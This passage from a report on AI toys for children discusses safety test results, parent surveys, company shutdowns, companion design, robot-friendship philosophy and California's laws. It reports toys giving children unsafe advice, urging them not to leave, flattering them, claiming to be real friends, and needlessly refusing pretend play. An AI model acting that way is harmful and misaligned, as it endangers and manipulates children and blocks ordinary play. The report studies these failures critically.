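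The tests also don't show that these tactics work on children. In the Washington study, a toy that wouldn't go to bed annoyed Elias so much that he tried to arrest it. A toy's pleading may keep some children playing and drive others away, and an adult who already knows what she is testing for can't tell which reaction is more common.

### How often would a child hear a bad answer?

Common Sense Media staff tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 with set questions and free play, using accounts with stated ages of 6 to 13. The organization rated 27% of the replies unsuitable for children.

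The failures varied widely in seriousness. Bondu explained a slang term for cannabis to a supposed six-year-old. Miko 3, talking to a supposed eight-year-old who liked jumping from high places, suggested far more dangerous places to jump from and added a reminder to be safe. Bondu responded well to a series of statements about self-harm and flagged them for the parents, but it then gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals without flagging that exchange.

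It would be a mistake to read 27% as the share of bad replies that a child would hear at home. The testers went looking for trouble, and some of their questions were not very childlike. One asked Bondu for the most abundant element in the Milky Way with a double-digit atomic number. (Bondu said iron, and the answer is neon.)

The assessment compares its 27% with a survey in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the actual rate is much higher. But the 27% is a share of replies, while the 4% is a share of parents. If 27% of everyday replies were unsuitable, a child would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.73¹⁰) of hearing at least one in the first ten. Parents do miss things, and another 33% said they weren't sure. Still, it is hard to believe that nearly every child heard something unsuitable early on and so few parents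 noticed, so the everyday rate is probably well below 27%.

Even a low rate adds up, though. Suppose that a toy answers badly in 1% of exchanges and that a child has 50 exchanges a day, or 350 a week. If each exchange is independent of the others, the chance of a week with no bad answers is

0.99³⁵⁰ ≈ 0.03

so the chance of at least one is about 97%. To bring that down to 5%, the toy could give a bad answer only about once in 6,800 exchanges. And to be reasonably confident that a toy was that good, testers would need about 20,000 exchanges without a single failure, which is more than a year of this child's conversation. People testing toys by hand are unlikely to get near that.

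The assumption that bad answers occur independently is doubtful, because PIRG found that failures come late in long conversations, and one bad answer may well lead to another. If the same 1% arrives in runs of seven, the child has a run about every two weeks, and the chance of hearing any bad answers in a given week falls to about 39%, but a child who does hear them hears seven in a row. Runs might be preferable if the toy slips up about cannabis slang, but they would be worse if it encourages a child to jump off things.

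Automated benchmarks, which send a fixed set of questions to a model and score its replies, could run enough tests. They would have to include long conversations to detect the drift that PIRG found. A text benchmark also would not test the microphone, which seems to have been the problem with the BBC's bear.

All of this concerns content, and a toy could pass every such test and still be bad for a child's play. Gabbo's refusal to open an imaginary present, for example, would pass. Common Sense Media's tests also can't confirm parents' fear that AI toys will replace traditional play, as it says they did, because the testers were adults and had no such play to replace. Its claim that children of five and under cannot reliably tell AI from real people needs some qualification too, because the five- and six-year-olds who made up stories with Fluffo the panda credited it with less of a mind than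 they did their parents.

### What parents want from AI toys

Nearly half of American parents have bought an AI toy or considered buying one, according to Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), a nationally representative survey published in January. The figure combines parents who bought a toy with those who only considered it, so it is a better measure of interest than of how many children have one.

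| What parents said about AI toys | Share |
|---|---|
| Helping my child learn is extremely or very important | 70% |
| I want the toy to be a companion | 22% |
| I don't want it to be a companion | 56% |
| I am likely to use one in place of screen time | 23% |
| I expect them to affect time spent on traditional play | 63% |
| I am concerned about the collection of personal information | 83% |
| I am concerned about hacking and other security risks | 80% |
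| I am concerned that the toy might say something inappropriate | 74% |
| I want the toy to save no data at all | 42% |

Current toys can't easily satisfy the 42% who want no data saved, since Common Sense Media found that the ones it tested record voices and save transcripts. Another 27% would accept saved data if they could see and delete it.

Parents want a tutor much more than they want a friend. Common Sense Media, which recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions, presents this mainly as a mismatch between what parents want and what companies sell, but the products apparently offer what 22% of parents want.

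Interviews help explain the mixture of interest and alarm. Oh and colleagues asked ten parents about AI in pretend play. Seven hoped it could take some of the load off them, and four of these mentioned keeping the children busy while the parents did something else. One parent called it a better alternative to YouTube. Three admitted they found pretend play mentally exhausting. One mother described the effort of putting herself "in the mind of a child", and another parent found the silliness hard and sometimes tried to get out of playing.

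Five imagined a more sociable use, in which the AI would suggest characters or plots and the parent would play with the child. This might avoid much of what worries people about AI toys, because the child would still have a human partner. But a tired parent might leave the room once the AI was entertaining the child.

The parents had different views about conflict between children and AI. One expected that a child would never have any with an AI, since it would "just do anything you say". Another wanted an AI to have "healthy disagreements" with a child who found socialising difficult, so that the child could practise. The product tests support the first parent's prediction for current toys, but a company could still try the second parent's idea.

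Nine of the ten parents feared that emotional attachment to an AI would weaken a child's relationships with people. Eight thought it would compete with human company, and one of them said the time to worry would be when a child had a stronger bond with the technology than with other people. Five parents were generally negative, three wanted to take part in the play themselves and two wanted to investigate further. Nine had completed graduate school, seven had household incomes of at least $150,000 and two worked on AI for a living, so their views may not be typical.

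Companies that sell monitoring software to parents also publish figures on how much children use AI companions, but these deserve more suspicion than the Common Sense Media survey. Families who pay for monitoring are not a random sample, and the companies sell more software when parents are worried. The software also monitors phones and computers, so it would miss most conversations with an AI teddy bear.

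### When the company closes

Play with an AI toy can end because the child stops or because the company that runs the toy shuts it down. The best-known example of a shutdown is Moxie, a $799 robot for children of about 5 to 10, which relied on a language model running on remote computers. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through and that the robots would soon stop working. The company could not promise refunds, but it offered parents a letter to help them explain the news to their children.

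Some parents posted videos of their children crying over the robot. These are good evidence that some children were upset, but they don't show how common the reaction was, because parents whose children weren't upset had little reason to post. The videos also end after a minute or two, so they don't show whether the children were still sad a month later. Children cry over lost teddy bears too, and few people consider teddy bears harmful for that reason.

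Embodied later released software that let owners run Moxie from a computer at home. Setting it up took patience and skill, so whether a child kept her robot friend depended on whether a parent could do it.

The case of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, concerns teenagers more than young children. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, so most of them had lost their characters a year before it went bankrupt. It declared bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used the app, as Futurism (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, which still needed court approval.

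The assets Character.AI put up for sale included users' conversations. *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (TechSpot, 2026) describes the objections. In announcing the auction result, Character.AI said that user data will move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. That protects minors' privacy better than the attorneys general had reason to expect. But it depended on a court case that drew 42 of them, and a small toymaker could go out of business without anyone checking where its recordings went. Even the BBC's investigation couldn't identify the maker of one bear, so there would be nobody to ask about its recordings.

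The boy in Mashhad did not have this problem, because a creditor cannot acquire secrets told to an imaginary friend.

Imaginary companions can also leave against a child's wishes. One girl in Mashhad worried that hers might never come back, and another companion, Bing, was often too busy to play. But a child who imagines a friend leaving can usually imagine the friend returning. Winnicott's Angus chose to give his rabbit away, and it still visited him. Moxie's owners, by contrast, got a shutdown date from a company that had run out of money.

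Retailers' removals and the new state laws may put some of the makers out of business, in which case more toys will stop responding. A child whose plush bear stops responding could make up its lines herself, as children have long done with ordinary plush toys, or she could decide that it is broken and put it away. The Moxie videos and the auction at Character.AI don't show which is more likely.

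## Which character traits the evidence supports

Designers have to choose an AI toy's character before it goes on sale, using incomplete evidence. None of the studies above gave children AI toys that differed only in character and then followed the children for months, so the recommendations here are inferences from theory, older machines and short observations of current toys. Some are much better supported than others.

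### Let the child lead the story

The companion should add little to a game and leave most decisions to the child. The experiment with robot and stuffed dogs suggests that a responsive toy takes over some of the work of playing. Oh and colleagues recommend brief prompts because an AI that supplies a whole storyline whenever a child pauses leaves her less reason to imagine what comes next. One father they interviewed wanted his children to be bored sometimes so that they would invent new worlds.

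The case for having the AI contribute more rests on Vygotsky's idea of a more capable partner, and on the needs of children who find pretending hard. *Tinker Tales* (2026) describes a compromise, a storytelling system in which the child makes the main decisions but the AI writes much of the story. The child chooses the characters, then a place, an object and an emotion for each stage. The AI turns these choices into a passage and asks questions that help the child develop it.

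Brookings' "90% kid" makes more sense as a share of decisions than of words. If the bear says "The door creaks open," the child can decide what is behind the door, but if it says "A troll jumps out," which is just as short, the bear has decided for her. A maker could instruct the bear to add at most one new fact per turn and to offer ideas only when the child asks.

There is fairly good evidence that responsive toys take over some of the acting in pretend play, but only weak evidence that this harms children's development. Children's enjoyment of being in charge may be the better reason for the rule.

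### Accept pretence and stay in it

Observations of AI toys support this trait more directly than any other. Gabbo disrupted one game by refusing an imaginary present and another by insisting that it never got tired. Dangol and colleagues recorded a milder case, in which a girl called Ivy asked Grem whether it liked swimming in the dump. Grem said it couldn't swim but would love a beautiful beach if it could. Ivy then asked about its inability to swim, and the conversation moved away from the dump. These are only a few incidents with clumsy products, but accepting an imaginary present would have had no downside.

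The main risk is that a young child will mistake a pretend feeling for a real one. A parent interviewed by Oh and colleagues would accept a sad character if something in the adventure had hurt it, but not one that seemed depressed and took the child out of the game. The companion's feelings should come from the story and stop when the child stops playing.

### Disagree, lose and take a telling-off

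Some children in Dangol and colleagues' study asked a toy to "get mad", or asked whether they could put it in timeout. The toys replied that they were there to chat and have fun. Children evidently want a toy to play both an angry parent and a naughty child, which a toy that is always cheerful can't do.

In advice published by Children and Screens, the psychologist Anne Maheux warns that AI companions that always agree may also lead young people to expect the same of friends, partners and parents. Her warning is mainly about teenagers and is a prediction rather than a finding, but it fits what Winnicott's theory implies about an object that always gives way.

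A more argumentative toy has risks too, since difficult imaginary friends don't seem especially good for children and a talking doll can sway their moral judgements. The companion should therefore disagree only within the game or about plain facts. It can insist that dragons hate soup, or that seven is more than six, but it shouldn't argue about whether a child's brother was unfair.

An AI companion should also play games honestly, at a level where the child sometimes wins. Xiao and colleagues report that a few children wrote rules telling their toys to tell the truth or not to cheat, so at least some children would not want a toy that loses on purpose.

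Insults are harder to handle. Dangol and colleagues ask how toys might "set boundaries, express resistance, or signal discomfort". But signalling discomfort implies a feeling, and children may take it seriously, as many seemed to take Robovie's protests. A better response to "you're ugly and dumb" might be "You sound cross with me," followed by silence, which neither rewards the insult nor punishes the child. If the child puts the bear in timeout, it can stay there quietly until she lets it out and then carry on as before, since sulking would be a mild form of the retaliation Winnicott warned against.

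The evidence against flattery is moderate, because product tests show that it is common and observations show children testing how far it goes. There is almost no evidence that practising disagreement with a toy helps a child disagree with people.

### Stay quiet and stop when asked

A companion should stop as soon as a child tells it to, whatever words the child uses. Children in the Washington study repeatedly failed to stop their toys, and product testers found toys that objected to being left. Dangol and colleagues argue that designers often treat a child's wish to stop as a failure, when moving in and out of a game is a normal part of play. The only obvious argument against this is that makers earn more if children keep talking.

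The case for a toy that never starts a conversation is less certain. It depends mostly on Winnicott's account of learning to be alone and on tests in which Bondu pestered someone who had ignored it. But children who used ToyTalk chose a playful or funny companion more often than a calm one. Oh and colleagues suggest that a voice agent might help shy children join in others' play, which would be hard if it always waited for them to speak. A parent could switch on prompts for a child who needs them, but the toy should come with them off.

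Silence can also be confusing, as it was for Nina when Grem didn't answer her. A child needs a way to tell whether the toy is listening, sleeping or broken. A small light would be enough, and better than a breathing movement, which would suggest that the toy was alive.

### Keep the character steady and remember little about the child

In ToyTalk, children mostly noticed when toys forgot things or contradicted themselves, which gives some support to Winnicott's rule that only the child may change a comfort object. Xiao and colleagues also cite research in which young children placed more value on things they had made than on equivalent things made by others. If the same applies to characters, a child may care more about a bear she has made brave than about one designed to be brave.

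Children rarely opened the settings during play, so the software should treat "you're brave now" as an instruction. ToyTalk also kept each saved version of a toy's settings. A commercial toy could use such a record to let a child restore last week's version of the bear if she regretted a change. By the same principle, a company should not alter the bear's personality through an update the family didn't request.

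A steady character needs some memory, but it doesn't need to know much about the child. The bear has to remember that its name is Mia, that it has a sister and that the carpet is lava, but not that the child cried on Tuesday. Oh and colleagues similarly recommend that an AI play partner could remember the rules of a game but should not use past conversations to strengthen a personal relationship. Maheux, again thinking mainly of teenagers, suggests that companions which remember less and sound less human might reduce over-attachment.

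However, forgetting can also upset a child. A boy who told the bear on Monday that his rabbit had died may be hurt when it asks on Tuesday how the rabbit is. The toy can avoid the worst of this by never asking about his life unprompted, and by remembering a personal fact if he asks it to. The evidence that children notice inconsistency is fairly good, but the studies described above did not compare toys with different amounts of memory, so the limit on memory rests mostly on a judgement about attachment and privacy.

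### Turn the child towards other people

The University of Cambridge advises parents to play with AI toys alongside their children and to keep the toys in shared rooms. Toy design could also encourage shared play. Jenny Gibson, who co-led the Cambridge study, suggests in Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026) that designers ask how a child would play with the toy and a parent or sibling together. For example, a toy bear might say "We need a doctor" when a girl's brother is in the room, and let her ask him to play the part. Current toys would do this poorly because they mix up speakers.

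Children often seem willing to involve family members when they interact with a companion, as the popularity of playing with Fluffo and a parent together suggests. In one of Dangol and colleagues' comic strips, a toy called a child a cry-baby. Sofia, a participant, drew herself confronting the toy and then asking her sister for help.

But a toy that responds to every secret with "tell a grown-up" would soon seem dismissive. Some children also turn to a companion because the grown-ups are the problem, like the girl in Mashhad who talked to hers while her parents argued. Invitations inside a game are less likely to annoy a child, and the toy can save "find an adult" for when something serious comes up.

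Oh and colleagues cite research on robots for autistic children that recommends clear transitions to play with family or peers and a gradually smaller role for the robot. That is a good model, and its aim is widely shared, but the evidence for any particular way of achieving it is weak. The studies cited here don't show whether a toy that prompts these transitions leads children to play more with people.

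### Can a machine be a friend?

The companion's statements about itself raise an older philosophical dispute. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), Robert Sparrow argued that people can benefit much from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is. He thought we have a duty to see the world accurately, and that makers who encourage the delusion therefore act wrongly.

In *The Crying Shame of Robot Nannies* (2010), Noel and Amanda Sharkey applied a similar worry to children left in the care of robots for long periods. They later argued that a robot deceives someone if it creates a false belief, even if its maker never meant it to, and that such deception is wrong when it causes harm. Elder (2016), writing about robots for patients, similarly advises against "manufacturing false friends".

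John Danaher is the best-known defender of robot friendship. An essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, starts from the critics' claim that the best friendships, which philosophers trace to Aristotle, require four things:

- Friends share values and interests.
- They present themselves honestly.
- They are on an equal footing.
- They do many different things together.

Critics say a robot fails these tests because it has no inner life and its apparent affection is a trick. Danaher replies that we know our human friends' minds only through their behaviour, so if a robot behaved as well as a friend does, we would have the same grounds for calling it one. *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), Danaher's later paper, defends this position at length.

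Danaher's second argument doesn't depend on the first. Many friendships are valuable because they are useful or fun. A regular tennis partner might lie about his job without spoiling the tennis. A robot could be a friend in that sense without feeling anything. Danaher adds that robots might support human friendships rather than replace them.

The first argument is weak for an AI toy because adults can judge it by more than its behaviour. They know that a company wrote the bear's character and that software produces its affection whether or not anything feels it. The second argument is stronger, but Danaher says it holds only if we can "keep relationship types separate in our minds". A tennis player can probably do this, but a young child may not be able to. Emily Goodacre, Gibson's co-author, points out that AI toys affirm their friendship with children who are only beginning to learn what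 friendship means.

Older children's answers are hard to interpret. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, cites a study of 6- to 10-year-olds in which 65% thought an AI assistant could be a friend and 41% thought they could trust it with a secret. Only 46% thought it could think, so at least 19% thought it could be a friend without saying that it could think. Some of them may have meant something like a partner for a game. Radesky and colleagues take the figures as a sign of too much trust, which is also plausible, especially for the secrets.

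*It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* proposes that friendship comes in degrees, and that people can already be friends with robots to some degree. Hornsby makes a distinction that is more useful for thinking about children. She separates people who believe a robot is their friend, whom she considers deluded, from people who play a game of friendship with it.

A child playing that game isn't deluded, so Sparrow's objection doesn't apply. She can call the bear her best friend, and the bear can play along. But Bondu claimed to be real as a friend in reply to a sincere remark about overuse, and neither the game nor Danaher's tennis partner example justifies that claim.

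### Feelings that fit the machine

*The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo, 2025) proposes that an AI system should prompt emotions that fit its real capacities and moral standing, whether or not it is called a "friend". A design can fail by making people care too much or too little, or by prompting the wrong kind of emotion, as when a system laughs while it suffers. If current toys feel nothing, the likely mistake is making people care too much.

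Schwitzgebel and Sebo regard attachment to stuffed animals as natural and healthy, and their proposal makes an exception for fiction and role play, provided ordinary attitudes return afterwards. They worry about attachments strong enough to make people sacrifice things that matter more. A child might, for example, refuse to visit a friend because her bear would be lonely. Crying when the bear goes to hospital in a game would be fine if she could happily leave it at home the next morning.

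Labelling a machine as non-sentient doesn't guarantee that users will respond to it with the right emotions. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a machine with an expressive face and a notice saying that it isn't sentient, meaning it can't feel pleasure or pain. A user might believe the notice and still feel that the machine was suffering. They suggest that designers who know people will read too much into a system should tone down its human features to compensate. That would apply to a soft toy with a loving voice. They also raise the possibility that governments should let adults buy emotionally misaligned AI, with clear labels, but prohibit its sale to children.

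*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the proposal assumes we can judge a system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo accept that experts disagree, and want AI systems to express that uncertainty. That uncertainty is hard to convey to a four-year-old. But a toy doesn't need to sound lonely to be fun, so its maker can leave out the loneliness without first settling whether machines could ever be conscious.

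Making the companion an animal can help a little. Elder recommends robots that are unlikely to fool people, such as Paro, a robot seal, because patients seldom meet real seals. By that reasoning, a dragon is a better choice than a realistic baby. But children readily attribute minds to talking trees and lagoons, so they may know that the toy isn't a real dragon and still think it has feelings.

### A dragon that tells the truth

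A companion can speak as a dragon and still answer truthfully when a child sincerely asks whether it is alive. Children interrupt their own play to explain that an imaginary friend is only pretend. The companion can also step out of the game, answer in a sentence or two, and offer to resume playing.

The toy first has to recognise that the question is sincere. "Are you alive?" may be part of the game if a knight has just stabbed the dragon, but it probably isn't if the child asks quietly at bedtime. The toy can ask, "In the game, or really?" If it still can't tell, it should give the true answer, because leaving a game by mistake interrupts play for a few seconds, while answering a sincere question in character could leave a child with a false belief about something she cares about. This rule should cover only questions about whether the toy is alive, has feelings or loves her, because a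 toy that left the game whenever it had a doubt would be as tiresome as Gabbo.

A suitable answer might be, "Really, I'm a toy with a computer inside. I'm not alive like you or a cat. In the game I'm a dragon." When a child says she loves the toy, Gibson thinks it should not say it loves her back. Gibson suggests that it call this sweet, explain that it is just a toy and a bot that doesn't have feelings "like you do", and say she can give it a hug. Gibson adds that someone would need to test such replies with families. The words "like you do" are also well chosen, because they keep the reply accurate even if nobody can rule out every kind of machine feeling.

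Van Straten and colleagues' work with robots suggests that children may feel less close to an honest toy and trust it less. That loss is acceptable if the closeness depended on a misunderstanding. The more serious problem is that a child under six may not understand the toy's honest answer, and so still needs an adult who can explain it.

### A bear that has to stay in bed

Suppose a five-year-old puts her AI bear under a blanket and tells it that it is ill and must stay in bed. She has made the bear a patient and put herself in charge.

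The bear might reply, "I'm an AI toy, so I can't get ill. What would you like to play?" The first sentence is true, but the child hadn't asked. The second invites her to choose a game when she has just chosen one. She can argue, give up, or ignore the reply and keep playing. Some children would manage to keep playing, but it would be harder than with a silent bear.

Or it might reply, "Oh no, I've got dragon flu! Only a moonberry can cure me. Let's fly to the Moon Forest and find one!" This accepts the illness, then chooses the disease, the cure, the destination and the next scene. It also gets the bear out of bed, which breaks her only rule. A child who had run out of ideas might be delighted, but one who was about to fetch a toy thermometer would have to drop her plan or overrule the bear. Adults watching a demonstration would probably like this reply best because it sounds the most imaginative,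 even though the toy supplies most of the ideas.

A third bear coughs, asks, "Do I have to stay in bed all day?" and waits for the child to answer. It accepts her rule and adds only that it would rather get up. She still has to decide what is wrong with it, what medicine it needs and whether to be a strict nurse or a kind one. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist quoted by Children and Screens, worries that AI companions give children no chance to be supportive because the companions have no needs of their own. A pretend illness lets her look after the bear without the toy claiming a real need.

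The third reply works only if the bear responds well to what the child does next. If she goes off to lunch, the bear shouldn't call after her. If she announces ten seconds later that it is better, it should go along with that. If she looks worried and asks whether it is really ill, it should tell her that toys can't get ill and that they can keep playing hospital if she likes. If she says the bear is going to die like Grandpa, the game may no longer be about the bear. It could then ask her to fetch her dad to help look after it, which brings in an adult without ending the game.

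With an ordinary toy bear, she would have imagined even the cough herself. The third reply is the best of the three for her play, but it isn't obviously better than no reply. If she is already busy with the medicine, the bear should do nothing.

### How age should settle conflicts

The traits sometimes conflict, most often when a child is upset and also wrong. Suppose she says, "Nobody likes me." A four-year-old needs comfort and someone to be with, so the toy should say that this sounds sad and suggest finding someone for a cuddle. With a ten-year-old, it can start with the same sympathy, then ask what happened and whether everyone was really unkind. It should still encourage her to talk to somebody she trusts. A flattering toy would instead say that it likes her, and perhaps that the others are mean, while a toy built to disagree would tell her that it isn't true.

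| Conflict | Ages 3 to 5 | Ages 6 to 8 | Ages 9 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree or comfort | Comfort first, and disagree only over small things in a game | Disagree in games and about plain facts, but not while the child is upset | Comfort first, then offer another view if the child wants one |
| Stay in character or explain | Treat a doubtful question about life or love as sincere | Ask whether the child means in the game or really | Let the child choose a signal for leaving the game |
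| Wait or help | Wait, and ask one simple question if the child seems stuck after speaking to the toy | Wait, and give an idea when asked | Leave the story to the child unless she asks for a partner |
| Remember or forget | Keep the character's name and the rules of the game | Also keep facts that the child asks it to remember | Show the child a list of what it keeps, which she can change |

These age bands are judgements supported by a little evidence. Children under about seven and a half did not reliably trust a thinking robot over a feeling one, which is a reason to be especially careful about mixing affection with advice at that age. The oldest group needs honest answers too, since most nine-year-olds thought the robot Robovie had feelings.

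A companion should use the child's age as a starting point but give priority to the child's current state. A nine-year-old in tears needs comfort before an argument, while a confident four-year-old may be delighted when a bear companion insists it is not tired and will not go to bed.

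## Limits and refusals

An age ban is the strongest limit anyone has proposed on AI toys. Some people would rather a five-year-old had no AI bear at all, even one that coughs, waits and answers honestly, though such a bear would be better company than most AI toys on sale.

### No AI companion below a certain age

Common Sense Media recommends no AI toys for children aged 5 and under, caution with them for ages 6 to 12, and no AI companions for anyone under 18. It also says that AI toys and companions share key features, which makes its advice for ages 6 to 12 puzzling. Under that advice, an eight-year-old may have a talking bear if her parents are careful, but a sixteen-year-old should not have a similar character in an app.

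Lawmakers have also found it hard to choose an age. The first draft of California's toy ban covered toys for children aged 12 and under (California Senate, 2025). The Office of Senator Steve Padilla later described a version of his bill that covered toys for under-18s, and the final law covers toys for under-16s. New York chose 12 and under.

The bill's supporters mostly cite sexual talk and advice about finding knives and matches, which are unsuitable for a child of any age. A California Assembly analysis also includes the bill author's account of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot. His case is a reason to worry about teenagers using companion apps, but it is little help in deciding where to draw the line for toys.

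The developmental evidence suggests a minimum age of around six. Children under about six have not been shown to understand a chatbot's disclaimers, and those under about seven and a half did not reliably prefer a thinking robot to a loving one as a source of facts. Many three-year-olds still need a blanket to settle. George Looker, who runs the early-years charity Babyzone, told the University of Cambridge that makers should market AI toys to parents only where "a robust evidence base exists" and the regulations are clear.

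The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that a ban denies children technology that might benefit them and discourages companies from investing in better products. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument in 2025 when he vetoed a bill that he thought might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. He wrote in his veto message, reprinted in a California Legislature analysis, that young people can't prepare for a world full of AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether". He signed the toy ban in September 2026. The two decisions are compatible, since a four-year-old, unlike a fifteen-year-old, has very little need to learn how to use AI.

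Early-years staff mention language practice more than any other benefit, but nobody has yet measured it with a toy like Gabbo. The case for AI playmates is stronger for isolated or disabled children, some of whom may otherwise have no playmate. The hospital trial of the robot bear Huggable is encouraging, although a person was speaking through the bear. Supervised use in a clinic or school would meet this need without putting the toys in every shop, but California's ban has no exception for therapy or research.

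A ban on toys may also push children towards products not designed for them, such as a general chatbot on a parent's phone. This objection is weakest for the youngest children. A three-year-old can't order a toy or install an app, so a rule that stops shops selling to her parents will mostly work, whereas a ten-year-old can find a substitute in minutes. A ban on selling open-ended companions for children under six seems justified until there is better evidence. For children aged six to eleven, the arguments are much more evenly balanced, and strict limits may work as well as a ban.

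### Stopping, time limits and being missed

California's new law on companion chatbots, Adam's Law, is the most detailed of the limits described here. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law protects everyone under 18, and its main duties begin on July 1, 2027. The text is available in *SB 1119* (2026) on the legislation tracker GovBuddy.

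Companies will have to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often. By default, notifications must be off, a session can last no more than an hour, and a child can spend no more than two hours a day on one company's companions. Only a parent can change these settings.

The time limits suit a teenager with a phone better than a five-year-old with a toy bear. An hour is long enough for a toy's safeguards to weaken, as they did in PIRG's tests. Two hours a day comes to about 60 hours a month, twice the free allowance on some of the products Common Sense Media reviewed. A child with toys from two makers could talk for four hours a day. For a child under six, sessions of 15 or 20 minutes seem a better default, but this is a guess because none of the studies above compared session lengths.

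A time limit can spoil a game if it arrives without warning. A bear that goes silent halfway through a pretend operation leaves the child wondering whether she broke it. It could say "One more patient, then I'm quiet", or slowly dim a light. When the child is the one who stops, the bear only needs to say "Bye". If it says it will miss her or be lonely, a kind child may feel guilty about leaving.

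Adam's Law also bars a companion from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, and from claiming to understand a child because of their special relationship. That rules out "I'll miss you", and the text has no exception for pretend play. A companion playing a dragon that is scared of thunder probably isn't making a claim about the software, and a court might well agree. A cautious company could still block every such sentence, which would lead to more toys that interrupt games as Gabbo did.

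The law also requires periodic reminders that the companion is an AI. In a long game, these could be as disruptive as any refusal. A maker could put them at the start, at the end and in the pauses between games, in words a child can follow.

### Romance, parents and the dead

No companion for children should have a romantic or sexual role. Radesky and colleagues call for "a zero benchmark for sexual or sensual content" in AI products that minors use, and Adam's Law bars companions from expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child. The evidence of harm comes mainly from research on children and teenagers groomed online by people, but Radesky and colleagues argue that grooming by a machine could have similar effects.

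Small children play at weddings, and a five-year-old may announce that she is marrying her talking bear. The bear can decline without lecturing her by asking to carry the rings instead and letting her choose a groom from her other toys.

In a game of families, the bear can play the mother, the baby or the dog, because the child assigns the parts and can change them. It should not claim to be the child's own mother, copy her mother's voice or make a parent's decisions, such as whether she may go outside. If she says at bedtime that she wishes the bear were her mummy, the game has probably stopped, and the bear should suggest calling for whoever is at home.

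Refusing to play a dead relative is harder because the child may want it so badly. Suppose a boy asks his bear to be Grandpa. With a silent bear, he can make Grandpa say whatever he remembers or needs, and he knows where the words came from. An AI bear would make up new remarks for a real man, and the boy can no longer ask his grandfather about them. The bear could reply, "I can't be your grandpa. What did he like to do?" and suggest that the boy ask his family for a story about him. Adam's Law has no rule about imitating relatives, living or dead. No study described here tested such imitation with children, so this limit is based on caution about grief and false memories.

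### Selling and remembering

A companion that a child loves is in a strong position to sell her things. Radesky and colleagues warn that a company can exploit a young person's attachment to a chatbot by putting the chatbot behind a paywall. Adam's Law bars companions from asking for gifts or purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship. This ban would probably cover the subscription request in Dangol and colleagues' comic strip.

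The law still allows some advertising. A company may not use personal information from the chat to target a child, but it may show her a clearly labeled advertisement based on an interest in goods that she expresses during the session. A girl who tells her bear that she wants a toy dinosaur could therefore hear about one for sale. A label is of little use to a four-year-old, particularly when the advertisement comes from the bear. For young children, a simpler and better rule is that the companion sells nothing and all messages about money go to the parents.

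The law's rules on memory are close to the earlier recommendation that a toy remember its own character but little about the child. Companies must turn off memory of past conversations by default, but they may keep what they need to identify the user, protect her or apply her preferences. The bear's name would presumably count as a preference. It is less clear whether a pretend rule from yesterday's game would, such as the carpet being lava.

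A toy that doesn't remember conversations may still record them and send the audio to its maker. Adam's Law bans the sale of children's personal information and restricts other uses, but it also requires companies to keep some records, so a "save nothing" rule can't be absolute in California. If a conversation indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, the company must keep the record for at least three years once it has had to give notice or learns of serious harm.

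### When a child reports harm

Sooner or later a child will tell a toy that somebody is hurting her. The toy should take what she says seriously enough to act, thank her for telling, make clear that she isn't in trouble and direct her to a person who can help. It shouldn't investigate. People who work with children learn to avoid leading questions, because these can suggest answers to a child and damage later evidence. A language model that fills gaps in a story is especially likely to ask leading questions.

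Adam's Law has few provisions on abuse. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either give the child quick access to a crisis line or notify a parent through a linked account, unless notifying the parent could seriously endanger the child. The law also prohibits a companion from discouraging a child who wants to tell an appropriate adult about a safety concern. But it doesn't require the company to notify anyone when a six-year-old says her uncle hits her. A crisis line is also of limited use to a child who can't yet make a phone call.

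Automatic alerts alone would fill the gap poorly. Suppose that 100,000 children each have 350 exchanges a week with a toy, and that the software wrongly detects abuse once in every 10,000 exchanges, producing 3,500 false alarms a week. If 20 children report real abuse that week and the software catches 18 of them, only about one alarm in 195 is genuine. These figures are invented, but abuse disclosures will realistically be rare, so most alarms will be false even with a good detector.

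A trained person would have to check the alarms, so strangers would read some children's conversations. That person could also decide whom to contact. An automatic message to the parents would be dangerous if a parent is hurting the child. For the same reason, a toy shouldn't always send the child to "Mum or Dad". It can ask, "Who is a grown-up you feel safe with?" and mention a teacher if the child can't think of anyone.

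### Three ways to refuse

A six-year-old playing dragons might ask her AI dragon where the matches are, because the dragon has run out of fire. The toy can refuse within the story, say no directly or hand the question to an adult.

When a child asks for fire, a companion playing a dragon might stay in the story and say, "My fire comes from red socks!" If she only needed fire for the game, this gives her some and lets the game go on. If she wants real matches, it fails, because she hasn't learned why she can't have them and may go looking for some. Staying in the story is also the wrong response to anything serious, because a child who says she is sad and hears about a magic rainbow has been ignored.

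A direct refusal could be "No, real matches can burn you. Leave them alone." This is clear and gives a reason in words a child knows. A refusal can fail by being too long, or by answering something the child didn't ask, as when the BBC's bear responded to a question about babies with a reply about suicide. Children also test a refusal by repeating the request, and a toy that agrees on the fifth attempt teaches them to keep asking.

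In a handover, the toy refers the child's question to an adult by saying, "That's one for a grown-up. Shall we ask your dad?" This suits questions that families answer in different ways, such as where babies come from or what happens after death. It fails if no adult is nearby, if the child's problem is with that adult, or if the toy does it so often that the child stops listening. The toy also can't check whether the conversation with the adult took place.

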